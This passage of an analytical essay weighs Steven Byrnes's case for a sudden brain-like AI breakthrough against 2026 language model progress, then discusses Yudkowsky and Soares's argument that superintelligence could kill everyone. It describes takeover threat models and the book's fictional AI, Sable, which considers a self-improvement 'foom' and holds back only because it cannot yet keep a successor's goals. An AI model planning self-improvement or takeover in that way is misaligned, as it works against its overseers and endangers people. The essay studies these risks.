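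The new AI would also arrive in a world that already had strong language models, which might have helped to find it. Byrnes doubted this in 2025. He classed language models with programming libraries and search engines, as tools that help researchers but don't do the research. He also wasn't sure he cared who made the discovery, because the danger he had in mind begins after it is made.

That answer is reasonable about the speed of the jump, but what the new AI could do with its lead still depends on the state of the world. Companies and governments could use strong language models to secure computers and watch for rivals. Byrnes thinks even five years of mediocre AI would leave a superintelligence plenty of openings, but his case is weaker if the AI of those years is much better than that.

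### The Riemann hypothesis, before and after

In his 2025 essay, Byrnes had to explain why nobody had found this powerful design despite the rewards for doing so. He pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which had a million-dollar prize and was still unsolved. He suggested that its proof might be elegant rather than intricate, and that the core of intelligence might be too.

Seventeen months later Alpöge and Claude proved it. Their proof is enormous and inelegant, which spoils Byrnes's example, though somebody may still find a short proof. This doesn't refute Byrnes, because he had not said that a language model couldn't prove it.

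His comparison with programming libraries has held up less well. Claude now does things a library doesn't, such as suggesting a crucial step in a proof or carrying out research tasks under supervision.

In July 2026, Byrnes argued in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) that models get most of their ability from imitating people, and that reinforcement learning mainly makes them more reliable. He used this to explain the year's earlier mathematical results. Suppose a solution takes 20 correct steps. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will practically never finish, while one that gets each right 95% of the time will finish in about a third of its attempts. Byrnes wouldn't count that improvement as finding a new path, because the first model could already take every step.

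In the comments he added that mathematicians who already know the background can understand such results quickly, without spending years absorbing new concepts. But nobody can yet read the Riemann proof, so it is hard to tell how much of it is new.

Even if Byrnes is right about where the ability comes from, his example shows how much a model can achieve without the kind of understanding he has in mind. A proof that only recombines familiar steps is still valid. Much of AI research might be doable in the same way, in which case language models could transform the field before anyone discovers his simple core.

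The events of 2026 fit his main claim better. People still choose the problems and direct the research, and no language model has built a billion-dollar company by itself.

### What would count against it

Byrnes admits that it is "tricky" to turn the limit he sees into predictions about what language models will do. He is confident that they could never invent science centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but that test would come far too late to be useful. In 2026 he also regretted writing that language models would "plateau". He said they might keep getting better at some things forever, as chess programs do, and still lack abilities that matter more.

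Parts of his view could be tested sooner. A language model that founded and ran a large company alone would count heavily against it, and so would one that mastered linear algebra from the textbooks in his experiment. The rest of his forecast would fail if somebody built a brain-like AI that needed huge clusters and many years of gradual improvement to become superhuman. Until one of these things happens, almost any news about language models is consistent with his view.

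That makes the defence logically sound but rather easy to make. Yudkowsky's 2008 forecasts were about how people would build general AI, and he made no exception for systems that learned from a vast amount of human text. Foom could still come from a later invention, but those forecasts were wrong, and general AI still offers no precedent for a sudden breakthrough on little hardware.

### The case without foom

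Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. Their warning is about the methods companies use now, so it doesn't depend on a brain-like design or a team in a basement.

They keep much of the older argument. They still think that AI can far surpass people, that its makers won't be able to give it the goals they want, and that its abilities may rise abruptly at some threshold. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk in *More Was Possible*, thought roughly the first two-thirds of it told the same story Yudkowsky and others had told between 2005 and 2008. She complained that the intelligence explosion gets only two sentences in the introduction, although she thought everything else depended on it.

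In supplementary material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their argument doesn't depend on rapid self-improvement, though they consider it "decently likely". The argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us, quickly or slowly. In the book's fictional catastrophe, an AI called Sable considers setting off a foom but decides that it can't yet, because it doesn't know how to make a more powerful version of itself keep its goals.

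So the conclusion doesn't depend on foom, or on one AI leaving the rest behind. Speed still affects how convincing it is, though. If AI improves over many years, people can study weaker systems, see what goes wrong and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares then need a reason other than speed to think that lessons from those systems would fail on a superintelligence, and that reason has to come from how AIs acquire their goals.
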